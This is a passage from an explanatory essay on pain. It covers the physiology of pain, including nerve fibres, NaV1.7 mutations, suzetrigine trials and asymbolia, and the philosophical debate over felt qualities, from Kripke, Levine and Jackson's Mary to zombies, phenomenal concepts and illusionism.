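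Others use closure without relying on the claim about computers. Hinrichs, Albarracin and colleagues (2026), in *Life as Plasmas*, use it as a strict test for dusty plasmas, electrically charged gases in which grains of dust can form lasting structures. Laboratory plasmas fail the test because they depend on a voltage and gas flow supplied by experimenters. Sarti and Citti (2026), in *A heterogenetic theory of living systems*, treat closure as a *fixed point*, a state that a process leaves unchanged, and simulate spots that maintain a boundary and divide. López-Díaz and Gershenson (2026), in *A Matter of Time*, add time to Rosen's diagrams, so that parts act, decay and return at different speeds. They warn that a diagram of closure does not show how an actual organism achieves it, and that finding out requires experiments on the organism.

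## What the physiology of pain explains

The arguments about repair, function and organisation do not depend on whether the organism feels anything. A tree can close a gash in its trunk, and few people think the tree feels pain. Pain is a good place to start examining feeling, because physiologists can trace it in some detail from injured tissue to the brain.

### From the skin to the brain

When someone touches a hot pan, the heat opens channels in the skin's nerve endings. These channels are proteins that form pores through the cell's membrane. One of them, TRPV1, opens at about 43°C and also in response to capsaicin, the substance that makes chillies taste hot. Mice without TRPV1 still avoid painful heat because other channels also respond to it.

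When the channels open, charged atoms flow in and slightly change the voltage across the membrane. Sodium channels then amplify the change. One type, NaV1.7, responds to small changes, and another, NaV1.8, supplies much of the current for the impulse that travels along the nerve fibre.

The impulses travel in two kinds of fibre. A-delta fibres have a thin layer of insulation and carry impulses at roughly 5 to 30 metres per second. C-fibres have no insulation and carry them at about one metre per second. If the finger is a metre from the spinal cord, the fast impulses arrive within a fifth of a second and the slow ones take about a second. This is why a burn often causes two pains, which *'Pain' Is a Generic Term* (2013) describes as a sharp one in a precise place and then a slow, burning one that is harder to locate.

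In the spinal cord, the fibres release chemical signals that excite other nerve cells. Some of these cells act on the arm muscles through a short chain of other cells, and the hand often starts to move before the pain begins. Others send signals to the thalamus, deep in the brain, and from there to several parts of the cortex, the brain's outer layer.

Pain depends on more than one region of the brain. One important region is the insula, a part of the cortex hidden in a deep fold. According to *Pain Perception and Modulation*, the back of the insula processes the strength and location of a painful stimulus, and the front combines this information with emotion.

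Signals also travel from the brain back down to the spinal cord, where they can weaken or strengthen the signals coming in. They do this partly by releasing the body's own opioids. This helps explain why a soldier may hardly notice a wound until the fighting is over, and why a dummy pill can relieve pain.

### Five things to explain

"Pain" can refer to several things that usually occur together:

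- *Detecting damage.* Nerve endings respond to heat, pressure or chemicals that could injure tissue. They still do so when a patient is under a general anaesthetic and feels nothing.
- *Withdrawing.* The hand jerks back. Some people with a severed spinal cord pull a foot away from a pinprick they cannot feel.
- *Reporting.* The person says that it hurts. Actors can say this when nothing hurts, and babies can't say it when something does.
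- *Minding.* The person finds the pain unpleasant and wants it to stop.
- *Felt quality.* This is what the experience is like for the person who has it, such as the hurt of the burn. Philosophers also call it a "quale" or "phenomenal character".

People who have lost a hand can feel pain where the hand used to be, so pain in the sense that matters here is an experience, not an injury. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on pain points out that people also talk about a pain in the finger as if it were something in the finger, such as damaged tissue.

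### People who cannot feel pain

In 2006 James Cox and colleagues studied six people from three families in northern Pakistan who had never felt pain. The researchers had first heard about a boy who performed in the street by pushing knives through his arms and walking on burning coals. He died after jumping off a roof, before they could examine him. By comparing the DNA of affected and unaffected relatives, they traced the condition to *SCN9A*, the gene for the sodium channel NaV1.7. Each family had a different mutation, and all six people had inherited their family's mutation from both parents. When the researchers put the mutated genes into cells in the laboratory, the channels did not work.

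Geneticists now know of more than 30 such mutations, according to *Functional confirmation that the R1488* variant in SCN9A results in complete loss-of-function*. Children with the condition bite and injure their tongues and lips. They often have no sense of smell, but they feel light touch and vibration normally and know where their limbs are. *Molecular pathophysiology and pharmacology of the voltage-sensing module of neuronal ion channels* reports that as adults, they may feel no pain from broken bones, burns or childbirth.

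Other mutations make NaV1.7 too active. *Defining the Functional Role of NaV1.7 in Human Nociception* links these to inherited pain disorders such as erythromelalgia, which causes attacks of burning pain, usually in the feet or hands. So pain changes when the channel becomes either less or more active, which is the sort of evidence Craver's test requires.

*Pathophysiology of Nociception and Rare Genetic Disorders with Increased Pain Threshold* describes two unrelated patients who felt no pain because NaV1.9, a different sodium channel from NaV1.7, was so active that it kept their nerve endings too excited to fire. The loss of NaV1.7 may also prevent pain partly through opioids. *Congenital Pain-Insensitivity Syndromes in Perioperative Anesthesia and Analgesic Target Identification* reports that in mice without NaV1.7, nerve cells release less of their chemical signal in the spinal cord,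 and a drug that blocks opioids can reverse the loss of pain.

These cases help explain how an injury normally leads to pain, and what pain is good for, since people without it keep injuring themselves. But people without NaV1.7 lose the felt quality of pain along with the protective behaviour and the reports, so their condition can't show why the signals hurt when they do get through, rather than itch or feel like nothing.

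### A drug that blocks one channel

The company Vertex designed suzetrigine to block NaV1.8, which is found mainly in the nerve cells outside the brain that respond to injury. American regulators approved the drug in January 2025 for moderate to severe short-term pain.

*Beyond Opioids* describes two early trials in patients who had just had a bunion removed or an abdominoplasty (tummy tuck). The researchers randomly assigned each patient to a dose of suzetrigine, a tablet that combined the opioid hydrocodone with paracetamol, or a placebo. Neither the patients nor the staff knew which treatment each patient received. The patients rated their pain from 0 to 10 on 19 occasions over 48 hours. Only the highest dose of suzetrigine, 100 mg followed by 50 mg every twelve hours, relieved pain better than the placebo.

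Two larger trials then tested that dose after the same operations. *From ion channel biology to clinical practice* reports that 168 to 396 patients per group completed the abdominoplasty trial, and 177 to 389 completed the bunion trial. Suzetrigine did better than the placebo in both. After an abdominoplasty, the median time for pain to fall by at least two points was 119 minutes with suzetrigine and 480 with the placebo. After bunion surgery, it was 240 minutes with suzetrigine and 480 with the placebo.

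The benefit was modest. Over the 48 hours, it averaged about one point on the scale after an abdominoplasty and just over half a point after bunion surgery. Suzetrigine caused less nausea and vomiting than the opioid tablet but did not relieve pain better. *Clinical Efficacy and Safety Profile of Suzetrigine* reports that one analysis of the bunion trial favoured the opioid tablet, though the difference was not significant when the analysis included patients' use of ibuprofen. The researchers had not designed the trials to show that the two treatments were equally good.

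*Suzetrigine, a NaV1.8 Inhibitor as a Novel Approach for Pain Therapy* describes another study of 256 people, in which 83.2 per cent rated the treatment as good or better. The study had no comparison group, and pain after surgery usually fades anyway, so the ratings are much weaker evidence that the drug works.

The randomised trials help to explain the intensity of pain. Because the researchers assigned the drug at random, they could conclude that blocking NaV1.8 lowered patients' pain ratings. A patient's rating is good evidence of how much something hurts, but the finding that fewer impulses mean less pain doesn't explain why impulses hurt at all.

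### Pain that people do not mind

In 1928 Paul Schilder and Erwin Stengel described a woman who barely reacted when they pricked, pinched or struck her. She could tell sharp things from blunt ones all over her body but did not seem to find any of it unpleasant. This condition is called *pain asymbolia*, and *Deep Brain Stimulation of the Posterior Insula in Chronic Pain* counts about 30 reported cases.

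In the best-known study, from 1988, Marcelo Berthier and colleagues examined six people who had recently had strokes. All six could recognise a stimulus as painful, but they did not pull away, and they showed no emotion or the wrong emotion. *Pain suffering and the self. An active allostatic inference explanation* adds that none of them reacted normally to threatening gestures, and that five did not react to verbal threats.

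The neurologist Norman Geschwind suggested that damage to the insula could cause asymbolia by disconnecting areas that process sensation from areas involved in emotion. The evidence for this is weak. *Preserved emotional awareness of pain in a patient with extensive bilateral damage* notes that the strokes had often damaged neighbouring areas too, and that no later study had found asymbolia after damage to the insula. It also describes a patient who still found pain distressing after losing much of the insula on both sides, along with other areas important for emotion. The reactions to threats also cast doubt on Geschwind's explanation. A threatening gesture doesn't hurt, so people with asymbolia may have lost a more general concern for their own safety.

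Whatever the cause, asymbolia suggests that recognising a pain and minding it depend on partly different processes in the brain. Whether these patients feel what other people feel is less clear. If unpleasantness is part of how pain feels, their experience must be different, even though they use the same word for it. If unpleasantness is only a reaction to the feeling, the felt quality could be the same. The patients' reports don't settle which account is right.

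### Pain as the firing of C-fibres

One way to fit felt quality into physiology is to say that it is something that happens in the brain, rather than a further effect of what happens there. In the 1950s the philosophers U. T. Place and J. J. C. Smart proposed the *identity theory*, which holds that sensations are brain processes, just as lightning is an electrical discharge. In its usual form, the theory says that pain in general is one kind of physical process. One objection to this form is the possibility of multiple realisation, in which pain is a different kind of physical process in different animals, such as humans and octopuses.

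The stock example of such an identity, that pain is the firing of C-fibres, is bad physiology. The sharp first pain of a burn depends on A-delta fibres, and some C-fibres carry signals for itch, warmth or gentle stroking. C-fibres are also outside the brain, so if an anaesthetist blocks the nerves higher up, the C-fibres in a burnt hand can fire without causing pain. Puccetti (1977) criticised the example in *The Great C-Fiber Myth*. Kripke (1980), who gave the most influential argument about it, admitted in *Naming and Necessity* that he knew "virtually nothing about C-fibers".

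But correcting the example doesn't solve the philosophical problem. In *Closing the Gap on Pain*, Polger and Sufka (2004) suggest reading "C-fibre firing" as a placeholder for whatever process neuroscientists eventually identify with pain. N will refer to that process here.

### Kripke's argument

Early identity theorists thought that pain was a brain process but might not have been, according to *Kripke on Mind Body Identity* (2015). Kripke argued that an identity of this sort, if true, could not have been false. Benjamin Franklin invented bifocals, but someone else might have done so, because "the inventor of bifocals" picks out whoever invented them. By contrast, "Mark Twain" and "Samuel Clemens" both name one man, who could not have failed to be himself. Kripke called an expression that picks out the same thing in every possible situation a *rigid designator*.

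Kripke took "pain" and the name of any brain process to be rigid designators. If pain is a brain process N, then neither could exist without the other. Yet it seems possible for either to exist alone, so an identity theorist has to explain why this only seems possible.

Heat raises the same difficulty, since it seems that molecules could have moved without there being any heat. Kripke thought it was easy to explain this appearance away, but that the explanation did not work for pain:

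| | Heat | Pain |
|---|---|---|
| The identity | Heat is the motion of molecules. | Pain is N. |
| What seems possible | Molecules move, but there is no heat. | N occurs, but there is no pain. |
| What might really be possible | Molecules move, but nobody feels it as heat. | N occurs, but nobody feels it as pain. |
| Whether the identity survives | Yes, because heat that nobody feels is still heat. | No, because a pain that nobody feels is not a pain. |

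Kripke also put this in terms of creation. To create heat, God only had to set molecules moving, and making creatures that feel warmth was a separate task. But if God made creatures in which N occurs and still had to do something more to make them feel N as pain, and not as a tickle or as nothing, then N is not the same thing as pain.

Some identity theorists replied that a brain state is a pain because of its causes and effects, just as Franklin was an inventor because of what he did. Injuries cause the state, and it makes people wince. Kripke found this "self-evidently absurd", because it implies that the very pain someone is feeling could have existed without being a sensation.

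Others turned to *functionalism*, the view that a mental state is defined by its causal role and not by the material that fills the role. This allows for pain without N, but Levine points out that it faces the same kind of argument. He borrows an example from Ned Block, in which the whole population of China is organised to fill every causal role that makes up human pain, and it seems possible that the population as a whole would not be in pain.

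Kripke did not claim to have proved his conclusion. The weakest step in his argument is from what seems possible to what is possible. Levine, in *On Leaving Out What It's Like*, accepts that anything that feels like pain is pain, but argues that this doesn't show that anything could feel like pain without N occurring. If pain is N, then people who imagine one without the other are imagining something impossible, however clear it seems.

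### Levine's explanatory gap

In 1983 Levine kept Kripke's comparison but drew a different conclusion from it. He argued that even if pain is a neural state N, the identity doesn't explain why N feels the way it does, a problem he called the *explanatory gap*.

Levine later used boiling water to show what a complete explanation looks like. Some fast-moving molecules near the water's surface escape into the air. As the water gets hotter, more escape, and the pressure of the vapour rises. When this pressure equals that of the air, large bubbles form and burst at the surface. Levine claims that anyone who understands this, and the rest of chemistry, cannot conceive of H₂O failing to boil at 100°C at sea level.

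The motion of molecules explains what heat does in the same way, but not why heat *feels* warm. Levine answers that the warm feeling is a state of the person, not of the hot object, so asking why heat feels warm is the same kind of question as asking why N hurts. If he is right, physicists could explain heat completely only because they did not count the feeling as part of it.

Nobody can set the feeling aside when explaining pain, because the feeling is what they want to explain. Levine thinks that however much physiologists add to their account of what pain does, we can still conceive of all of it happening without hurting.

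A materialist might say that N hurts as a basic fact, like the strength of gravity. Levine finds this odd, because physicists expect basic facts to be about the simplest things in nature. Felt qualities seem to arise only in highly organised systems, and he expects facts about such systems to follow from facts about their parts.

The gap also makes it hard to know which identity is true. Levine imagines aliens with hydraulic nervous systems who behave just as we do when we are in pain, but valves open in them where N would occur in us. They feel pain like ours if pain is "N or the opening of these valves", but not if pain is N alone. Everything we can observe in humans fits both identities equally well. If we knew which features of N made it hurt, we could check whether the valves had them too.

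### Whether an identity needs an explanation

Papineau replies that there is nothing to explain. Someone who learns that Mark Twain was Samuel Clemens can ask why he used two names, but not why Twain *was* Clemens. Papineau thinks people feel a gap because they have not really accepted that pain is N. They still picture N as producing pain, and so they wonder how it does.

He also doubts that the gap arises because we can't deduce the facts about pain from the physical facts alone. No one could deduce from those facts alone that today is Tuesday, he says, yet no one finds that mysterious.

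Polger and Sufka accept the demand for an explanation and try to meet it. They argue that identities become convincing when they follow from a well-supported theory. No one who accepts atomic theory, for example, still wonders whether gold is the element with atomic number 79. They admit that neuroscience has no theory this general, but they hope to match the structure of experience with the structure of brain processes in increasing detail. The two pains of a burn give a simple example of how this might work, since the delay between them matches the difference in speed between the two kinds of fibre. But that match explains only why one pain follows the other, and it would hold just as well if the second sensation were an itch.

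Levine agrees that it makes no sense to ask why a thing is itself. Seeger sets out Levine's answer in *The Reductive Explanation of Boiling Water in Levine's Explanatory Gap Argument*. A person who asks why water is H₂O may want evidence, or may want to know how one thing can have both sets of properties. Once chemists have answered both questions, nothing is left to ask. But someone who knew all the evidence that pain is N could still sensibly ask how N can be something that hurts. Levine calls an identity *gappy* if it leaves such a question open.

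Seeger objects that Levine will not convince a materialist merely by saying that the identity involving pain leaves an explanatory gap and the one involving water does not. Part of Levine's explanation is that we think about pain and water differently. As Kostić (2011) describes it in *The Explanatory Gap Account and Intelligibility of Explanation*, we think about pain through the experience itself, whereas the concept of water is more like a label for a substance.

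Kostić replies that two ways of thinking can still be about one thing. He uses another of Block's examples, in which a teacher shows a student the same cat twice and the student thinks there are two cats. The example supports the claim that pain could be N, which Levine never denied, but it does less to remove the gap. Once the student learns that there was only one cat, he no longer wonders how it could be both, whereas people who are told that pain is N usually still wonder how it could be.

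Papineau would say that the student is simply better at believing what he has learned. Papineau also has a reason to accept identities of this kind. Pain makes people move, and if every bodily movement has a sufficient physical cause, the pain must be physical to play any part in causing the movement. Levine takes this argument seriously too, but he has moved away from materialism. In *Modality, semantics, and consciousness*, Levine (2013) says that the best explanation of the gap may be that felt qualities are something more than physical, though he finds it unclear what that would involve.

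Papineau's argument from causes is a good reason to look for an identity even if the gap remains. But it doesn't determine which identity is true, because the opening of their valves makes Levine's aliens pull away from a hot pan, just as N makes us pull away.

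## Arguments that felt qualities cannot be deduced from physical facts

Long before Levine described the explanatory gap, Broad argued that no one could deduce the smell of ammonia from physics alone. Frank Jackson and David Chalmers later used the same idea to argue that physicalism is false.

### The smell of ammonia

Broad took the example of ammonia from chemistry books. An electric discharge through a mixture of nitrogen and hydrogen produces a gas with three hydrogen atoms to each nitrogen atom. The gas dissolves easily in water and has a pungent smell. If chemistry is mechanistic, Broad's mathematical archangel could deduce all of this except the smell. He could predict how the gas would change the lining of a human nose and the nerves behind it. But he could not know that a smell would accompany these changes, let alone that particular smell, unless he had smelled ammonia or been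 told about it.

Yet Broad thought the archangel might be able to deduce how an animal breathes, which looks much harder. He reasoned that breathing is behaviour, whereas a smell is what he called a "pure quality". Saying that something eats, or combines with something else, describes how it relates to other things, and would make no sense if that thing were alone in the world. But Broad thought it logically possible for a red thing to be all that existed, since calling it red doesn't relate it to anything.

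Broad argued that no one could predict colours or smells from physical facts alone. Breathing is a kind of movement, and we can describe movements nobody has seen by giving a direction and a speed. But no one could get from the general idea of colour to the idea of sky-blue without having seen that shade. So even someone who knew that every colour goes with some kind of vibration could not predict that a particular vibration would go with sky-blue. Broad concluded that the laws connecting physical events with colours and smells must be brute facts, with at least one law for each kind of quality. He thought this was true even if objects only seem to have colours, because the seeming would need laws too.

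Broad accepted that breathing might also depend on a brute law. But nobody could prove that it did, because a failure to deduce it might be due to poor mathematics or ignorance of microscopic structure. He thought neither could account for a failure to deduce smells. The closing of a cut is behaviour in his sense, and the pain is a pure quality, so his distinction gives a reason to expect that physics could explain the closing but not the pain.

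The argument has a weak point. The archangel may lack the idea of the smell only because smelling something is the usual way to get it. That would be a fact about how minds acquire ideas, and the smell could still be a process in the nerves that the archangel has already described.

### Mary's room

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Qualia* quotes a similar thought from Nicholas Maxwell, who wrote in 1965 that a complete physical description would leave out what it is like to be a living human being. But the current debate began with the Australian philosopher Frank Jackson's *Epiphenomenal Qualia* (1982).

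Jackson started with a man called Fred, who sorts ripe tomatoes into two groups that look the same to everyone else. If someone shuffles the tomatoes while Fred is blindfolded, he sorts them the same way once the blindfold is off. He says the two groups look as different to him as yellow and blue. Scientists could learn everything about Fred's eyes and brain, but Jackson thought they still wouldn't know what the extra colour was like. If surgeons then learned to transplant Fred's visual system, people would expect to find out.

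His other example became much more famous. Mary is a brilliant scientist who has spent her life in a black-and-white room, learning from black-and-white books and television. She knows all the physical facts about colour vision, including what causes each brain state and what each one does. Then she leaves the room and sees a ripe tomato. Jackson (1986), in *What Mary Didn't Know*, set out the *knowledge argument* roughly like this:

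1. Before she leaves the room, Mary knows every physical fact about other people.
2. Before she leaves the room, there are facts about other people that she does not know, because she learns some when she leaves.
3. So some facts about other people are not physical facts.

The argument is about other people because a physicalist can easily admit that Mary learns new facts about herself when she sees the tomato. Before then, there were no facts about *her* seeing red for her to know. The problem for the physicalist is that she also seems to learn that other people's experiences of tomatoes had a certain feature all along, which she didn't know about despite studying those people for years.

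Jackson also denied that the argument depends on what Mary can imagine. If physicalism is true, he said, she should already know what seeing red is like without having to imagine it. She also isn't just slow to draw conclusions. When she sees the tomato, she won't think she could have worked this out earlier by trying harder.

### What Mary gains

Daniel Dennett argued in 1991 that Mary would learn nothing. In his version of the story, someone tries to trick her with a bright blue banana, but she isn't fooled because she knows exactly how blue and yellow things affect her nervous system. Dennett thought people expect her to be surprised only because they imagine her knowing a great deal rather than everything. According to the encyclopedia entry *Knowledge Argument*, defenders of the argument answer that we need to understand only what *kind* of knowledge Mary has, and that more of the same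 kind would not seem to help. The banana example also doesn't establish that Mary knew beforehand what seeing blue would be like, since she might identify the colour from her own reactions once she sees it.

David Lewis and Laurence Nemirow held that Mary gains an ability and no new facts. Someone can know all the physics of cycling and still be unable to ride a bicycle. On their view, Mary similarly learns how to recognise, remember and imagine red.

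Jackson agreed that Mary gains these abilities but doubted that they are all she gains. Suppose that she once heard a lecture on whether anyone can know what goes on in other minds. After seeing the tomato, she thinks she now knows more about other people's experiences. Then she remembers the lecture and wonders whether she is generalising wildly from her own case. Her abilities stay the same while she wavers, so Jackson argued that she must be wondering about a fact, though he admitted that this wasn't a proof.

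Another problem with the ability reply is that people can tell apart many more shades than they can remember. While Mary looks at one exact shade of red, she presumably knows what it is like to see it, even if she could not pick it out or imagine it a minute later.

Paul Churchland suggested that Mary gains acquaintance. A person can know many facts about Paris without knowing Paris, and a visit does not show that there are two cities. Churchland took Jackson to be arguing that Mary knows everything about brain states but not everything about sensations, so the two must be different. Jackson replied that he had never said Mary knew everything about brain states, because if they have felt qualities, she is missing something about them too. He added that the kind of knowledge doesn't matter, only whether there was something she didn't know. This last point assumes that becoming acquainted with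 a quality means learning a truth about it, an assumption Earl Conee later denied.

Churchland also objected that the argument would refute dualism, the view that felt qualities are not physical, as well as physicalism. If a dualist gave Mary black-and-white lectures about these qualities, she would still learn something when she saw the tomato. Jackson replied that such lectures could teach her all of physics, but there is no reason to think that they could teach her everything about non-physical qualities. This is a fair answer to Churchland, but Jackson is assuming that every physical fact can be taught in a black-and-white lecture. A physicalist could say that what it is like to see red is a physical fact that people can learn only by seeing red, which would make Jackson's first premise false.

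Other physicalists say that Mary gains a new concept of a fact she already knew, just as someone might know that a glass contains H₂O without realising that it contains water. Jackson thought Mary's case was different because she can work out all the logical consequences of what she knows. Physicalists therefore have to explain why she could not reason logically from one concept to the other.

### Jackson changes his mind

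In 1982 Jackson believed that felt qualities have no effect on the physical world, a view called *epiphenomenalism*. He thought the brain might produce both the hurt of a burn and the movement of pulling away, even though it seems obvious that the hurt helps cause the movement. Similarly, in a Western, the image of Lee Marvin's fist seems to knock back the image of John Wayne's head, but the film and the projector produce both images.

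Oddly, this means that if Mary looks at the tomato and says "So that's what red is like", the felt quality of her experience has nothing to do with why she says it. Jackson later decided that people know what their experiences are like because those experiences leave traces in memory, so they do have effects. By the time of *Postscript on Qualia*, he thought that someone with enough physical information could deduce the redness of red, despite appearances.

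In *Mind and Illusion*, Jackson tried to explain why experiences seem to have non-physical qualities. When someone sees a red ball coming towards them, "red" and "moving" describe how the world is represented, and so how it would have to be for the experience to be accurate. They don't describe the experience itself. Jackson thought that he and other dualists had mistaken the redness that an experience represents for a property of the experience. Physicalists can admit that experiences represent things as having some special non-physical redness without accepting that such redness exists, just as they can admit that some people believe in fairies.

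A belief can also represent a ball as red, and beliefs don't feel like seeing. Jackson answers that an experience represents many things at once, and inseparably. Nobody can see a ball's colour without seeing some shape, though a sentence can mention the colour alone. Experience also represents things immediately, represents them as acting on the senses, and has its own role in changing what a person believes. He thinks that a state with all these features will have a feel, and that nothing else is needed. Mary enters such a state for the first time when she sees the tomato. She may think she has learned a new fact, but she has only gained the abilities that Lewis and Nemirow described.

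Jackson's account is more convincing for colour than for pain. Separating an experience from what it represents helps with pain too, since someone who tells a doctor that a pain is moving down their arm does not mean that an experience is travelling through the arm. But Jackson himself notes that philosophers who doubt this approach usually point to bodily sensations, because how much we dislike a pain is arguably part of how it feels. Saying that an experience represents damage in a finger may not explain why it hurts.

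Jackson hasn't entirely lost his old intuition. When Sobrado (2025) asked him in *Conversation with Frank Jackson* whether anything about experience still bothered him, he said he sometimes has to remind himself of the case for his present view.

### The zombie argument

In philosophy, a *zombie* is a physical duplicate of a person that has no experiences. If a zombie cuts its finger, its nerves fire, it pulls its hand away and it says that the cut hurts, but it feels nothing.

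Jackson discussed an argument of this kind in 1982 and thought it was weaker than his own, because many people sincerely denied that zombies were possible. Robert Kirk, who had helped to introduce the idea in 1974, was having doubts by 1979. Chalmers made the argument famous in *The Conscious Mind* (1996). With one assumption that he usually takes for granted written out as the first premise, it goes like this:

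1. People have experiences with felt qualities.
2. It is conceivable that there is a world physically identical to ours, with nothing added, in which nobody has such experiences.
3. If this is conceivable, it is possible.
4. If it is possible, and people in our world do have such experiences, then physicalism is false.
5. So physicalism is false.

A situation is *conceivable*, in the sense Chalmers needs, if even perfect reasoning would find no contradiction in it. This is a stricter test than picturing something. Some people might think they can conceive of a largest prime number, until they follow Euclid's proof that there isn't one. A situation is *possible* if things really could have been that way, even if the laws of nature would have had to be different. Chalmers can therefore accept that there are no zombies in our world and never will be.

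*Objections to the second premise.* Dennett thinks that people who claim to conceive of zombies haven't really done so. They have to imagine a creature that remembers its childhood, worries about the dentist and argues about consciousness, and then imagine that something is still missing. A related objection is that Chalmers's zombie twin would write the same books as Chalmers and defend its own consciousness for the same physical reasons. If those reasons are enough to explain the twin's books, it is hard to see what consciousness contributes to Chalmers's. Chalmers replies that the twin would say the same things but have different beliefs, because a belief about one's own experience partly consists of that experience. The objection makes zombies seem very strange, but it doesn't show that the idea of them is contradictory.

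One objection to the third premise is that most people could once conceive of water without H₂O, which turned out to be impossible. Chalmers answers, much as Kripke did about heat, that they were conceiving of a different liquid that filled the rivers and looked like water, which is possible, and wrongly describing it as water. He agrees with Kripke that no such explanation works for pain.

Keith Frankish tries to use the premise against Chalmers. He asks us to conceive of an "anti-zombie", a being that is physically identical to one of us, has nothing non-physical about it, and is conscious. If whatever is conceivable is possible, anti-zombies are possible. In that case the physical facts alone are enough for consciousness, so any being with the same physical make-up must be conscious, and zombies are impossible. So zombies and anti-zombies cannot both be conceivable in the strict sense.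 Chalmers can say that only zombies are, but most people will probably find it hard to tell which idea contains a contradiction, which is a reason to be careful about relying on either.

Many physicalists say that the physical facts make pain necessary, but that nobody can deduce pain from those facts. Jackson, though now a physicalist himself, thinks they can't hold both views. He compares the case to the discovery that the temperature of a gas is the average energy of its molecules. He argues that if our concept of temperature did not already tell us that temperature is whatever plays a certain role, we could just as well have concluded that gases have molecular energy and no temperature. Similarly, if nothing about experience follows from the physical facts, and those facts explain all our evidence, a physicalist has no reason to believe in experience as well. A physicalist might answer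 that having experiences is reason enough. But Jackson is right that it's odd to say physics accounts for all our evidence and then rely on evidence that nobody could derive from physics.

Some philosophers object to the fourth premise because physicalism is a claim about our world, so it doesn't matter what happens in others. Jackson replied in 1982 that if our exact physical duplicates in another world lack something we have, then we have something non-physical in this world.

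A more serious objection draws on Bertrand Russell's idea that physics may describe only what matter does, such as how an electron responds to a field, and not what matter is like in itself. If felt qualities depend on that inner nature, a zombie could match us in everything physics describes and still be made of different stuff. Experience would then not be something added to matter. Chalmers takes this view seriously, though whether it counts as physicalism depends partly on how physicalism is defined.

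### Phenomenal concepts

Some physicalists use the *phenomenal concept strategy*: they accept that we can conceive of zombies and try to explain why without assuming that zombies are possible. A *phenomenal concept* is the concept of an experience that people get by having that experience.

In 1990 Brian Loar compared our concepts of felt qualities to the ability to recognise something when it turns up again, without any description of it. Papineau suggests that we use an actual or imagined pain to think about pain with such a concept, much as a sentence about a word may contain that word in quotation marks. On either account, these concepts contain no description of the brain, so we cannot connect them with neuroscience by reasoning alone. Mary therefore cannot deduce what red is like, and we can imagine N, the brain process that neuroscientists might identify with pain, without any pain.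 All of this would be true even if pain *is* N.

The strategy also explains why the difficulty arises for pain and not for boiling water, since people can have the concept of boiling without undergoing it themselves.

In 2007 Chalmers replied with a dilemma based on whether we can conceive of a world that has all the physical facts but lacks whatever is special about our phenomenal concepts.

- If we can, then the physical facts do not explain C. The strategy has replaced one gap with another.
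- If we can't, then zombies have C too. But zombies aren't in our position, since we know what pain is like and they don't. So C cannot be what explains our position.

Katalin Balog defended the strategy in 2012 by accepting the first possibility. She argued that if our concept of pain contains pain, then C includes an experience. The strategy already explains why we can conceive of the physical facts without any given experience, so we should expect to be able to conceive of them without C. She therefore sees this as another instance of the original gap.

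Other defenders, including Peter Carruthers and Bénédicte Veillet, accept the second possibility. They say that zombies would be in the same position as us, provided we describe that position without assuming that it involves felt qualities. Like us, zombies would have inner states that they recognise directly and cannot deduce from neuroscience.

Balog's reply seems to show that physicalism is consistent with the gap. But it would not satisfy Levine, because someone who accepted all of it would still not know why N hurts.

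### Illusionism

Frankish and Dennett take a more radical position, which Frankish named *illusionism* in 2016. It holds that experiences don't have felt qualities and that introspection misleads people into thinking they do. On this view, a burn still puts someone in a state that grips their attention and makes them cry out and want relief. Illusionists call this state pain and think it matters. They deny only that it also has a simple, private quality that an account of these effects would leave out.

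If illusionists are right, we need to explain why people are so sure they have felt qualities, rather than how the brain produces them. This looks like a more ordinary scientific problem, because being sure of something affects what people say and do. Zombies would be just as sure as we are, and for purely physical reasons. An illusionist can argue that if those reasons also explain our conviction, the conviction is poor evidence that felt qualities exist.

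Jackson told Sobrado that he may sound a bit like Dennett and Frankish, though he does not deny that there is something it is like to see yellow. He pointed out that people often write about what seeing yellow is like when they are not looking at anything yellow. They are then relying on beliefs and memories, which brains could get wrong.

The main objection to illusionism, pressed hard by Galen Strawson, is that an illusion of pain would hurt. Two lines of equal length can look unequal, the objection goes, but if it seems to someone that they are in agony, they are in agony. Illusionists reply that "seems" has two meanings. If it means that the person has an experience with a felt quality, the objection assumes what it is supposed to prove. If it means that the brain represents the person as having such an experience, the representation could be false. Many people think this reply still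 leaves out the felt quality of pain.

Chalmers, in *Moving Forward on the Problem of Consciousness*, makes a similar complaint about Dennett. When Dennett examined his own experience, he reported finding only reactions and abilities that needed explaining, such as being moved to tears. Chalmers says he finds much more obvious things, including emotions and the visual field. Dennett asked for independent evidence of experience. Chalmers answers that experience is one of the things theories have to explain, not a theory introduced to explain something else. He adds that in informal surveys, even at Dennett's university, a large majority thought that something besides functions needed explaining.

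Those surveys are weak evidence, because an illusion that everyone shares would produce the same result. But illusionists ask people to give up something that seems more certain than any theory of the brain, so they need to explain in detail how the illusion works. So far they have mostly offered outlines.

### How philosophers divide

The most recent large survey of professional philosophers took place in October and November 2020. Bourget and Chalmers (2023), in *Philosophers on Philosophy*, report that 1,785 of the 7,685 people they invited completed it. These are the percentages who accepted or leaned towards each answer, leaving out those who skipped the question or did not know the subject well enough:

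| Question | Answers |
|---|---|
| Mind | Physicalism 51.9; non-physicalism 32.1; other 15.9 |
| Zombies | Inconceivable 16.4; conceivable but not possible 36.5; possible 24.4; other 22.5 |
| Consciousness | Functionalism 33.0; dualism 22.0; identity theory 13.3; panpsychism 7.5; eliminativism 4.5; other 22.7 |
| Is there a hard problem of consciousness? | Yes 62.4; no 29.8; other 7.9 |

Panpsychism holds that mind or experience is present throughout nature. Eliminativism, which denies that consciousness exists, is the option closest to illusionism. Chalmers calls the problem of explaining why physical processes come with experience the hard problem. About 1,000 people answered each of the last two questions, and more than 1,600 answered each of the others. Fewer than a quarter of those invited took part, so the results may not represent the profession very well.

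More than twice as many philosophers thought zombies conceivable but impossible as thought them inconceivable. So most opponents of the zombie argument reject its third premise, that if zombies are conceivable, they are possible. *Lay perspectives on the physical and non-physical nature of consciousness* (2025) found that both physicalist and non-physicalist attitudes were common among the public, though it warns against taking such beliefs at face value.

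A physicalist has to reject at least one premise of each argument. Illusionists reject the first premise of the zombie argument, that people have felt qualities, and so they also deny that Mary learns a truth about such qualities. Philosophers who define experience by what it does can accept that people have experiences but must deny that zombies are conceivable. They usually say Mary gains only an ability, or nothing. Philosophers who rely on phenomenal concepts accept that zombies are conceivable but deny that this makes them possible. They also have to reject the last step of Jackson's argument, because they think Mary can learn something new to her without learning a non-physical fact.

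Someone who accepts both arguments has to deny a premise of Papineau's argument from causes. A dualist can deny that every bodily movement has a sufficient physical cause, and expect physiologists to find movements that lack one. Or, like Jackson in 1982, a dualist can say that the felt pain of a burn never makes anyone pull their hand away.

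## Whether consciousness is like life

Many people who find zombies conceivable have a strong sense that a complete account of what the brain does would still leave something out. Dennett thinks someone could have had the same sense about life, and would have been wrong.

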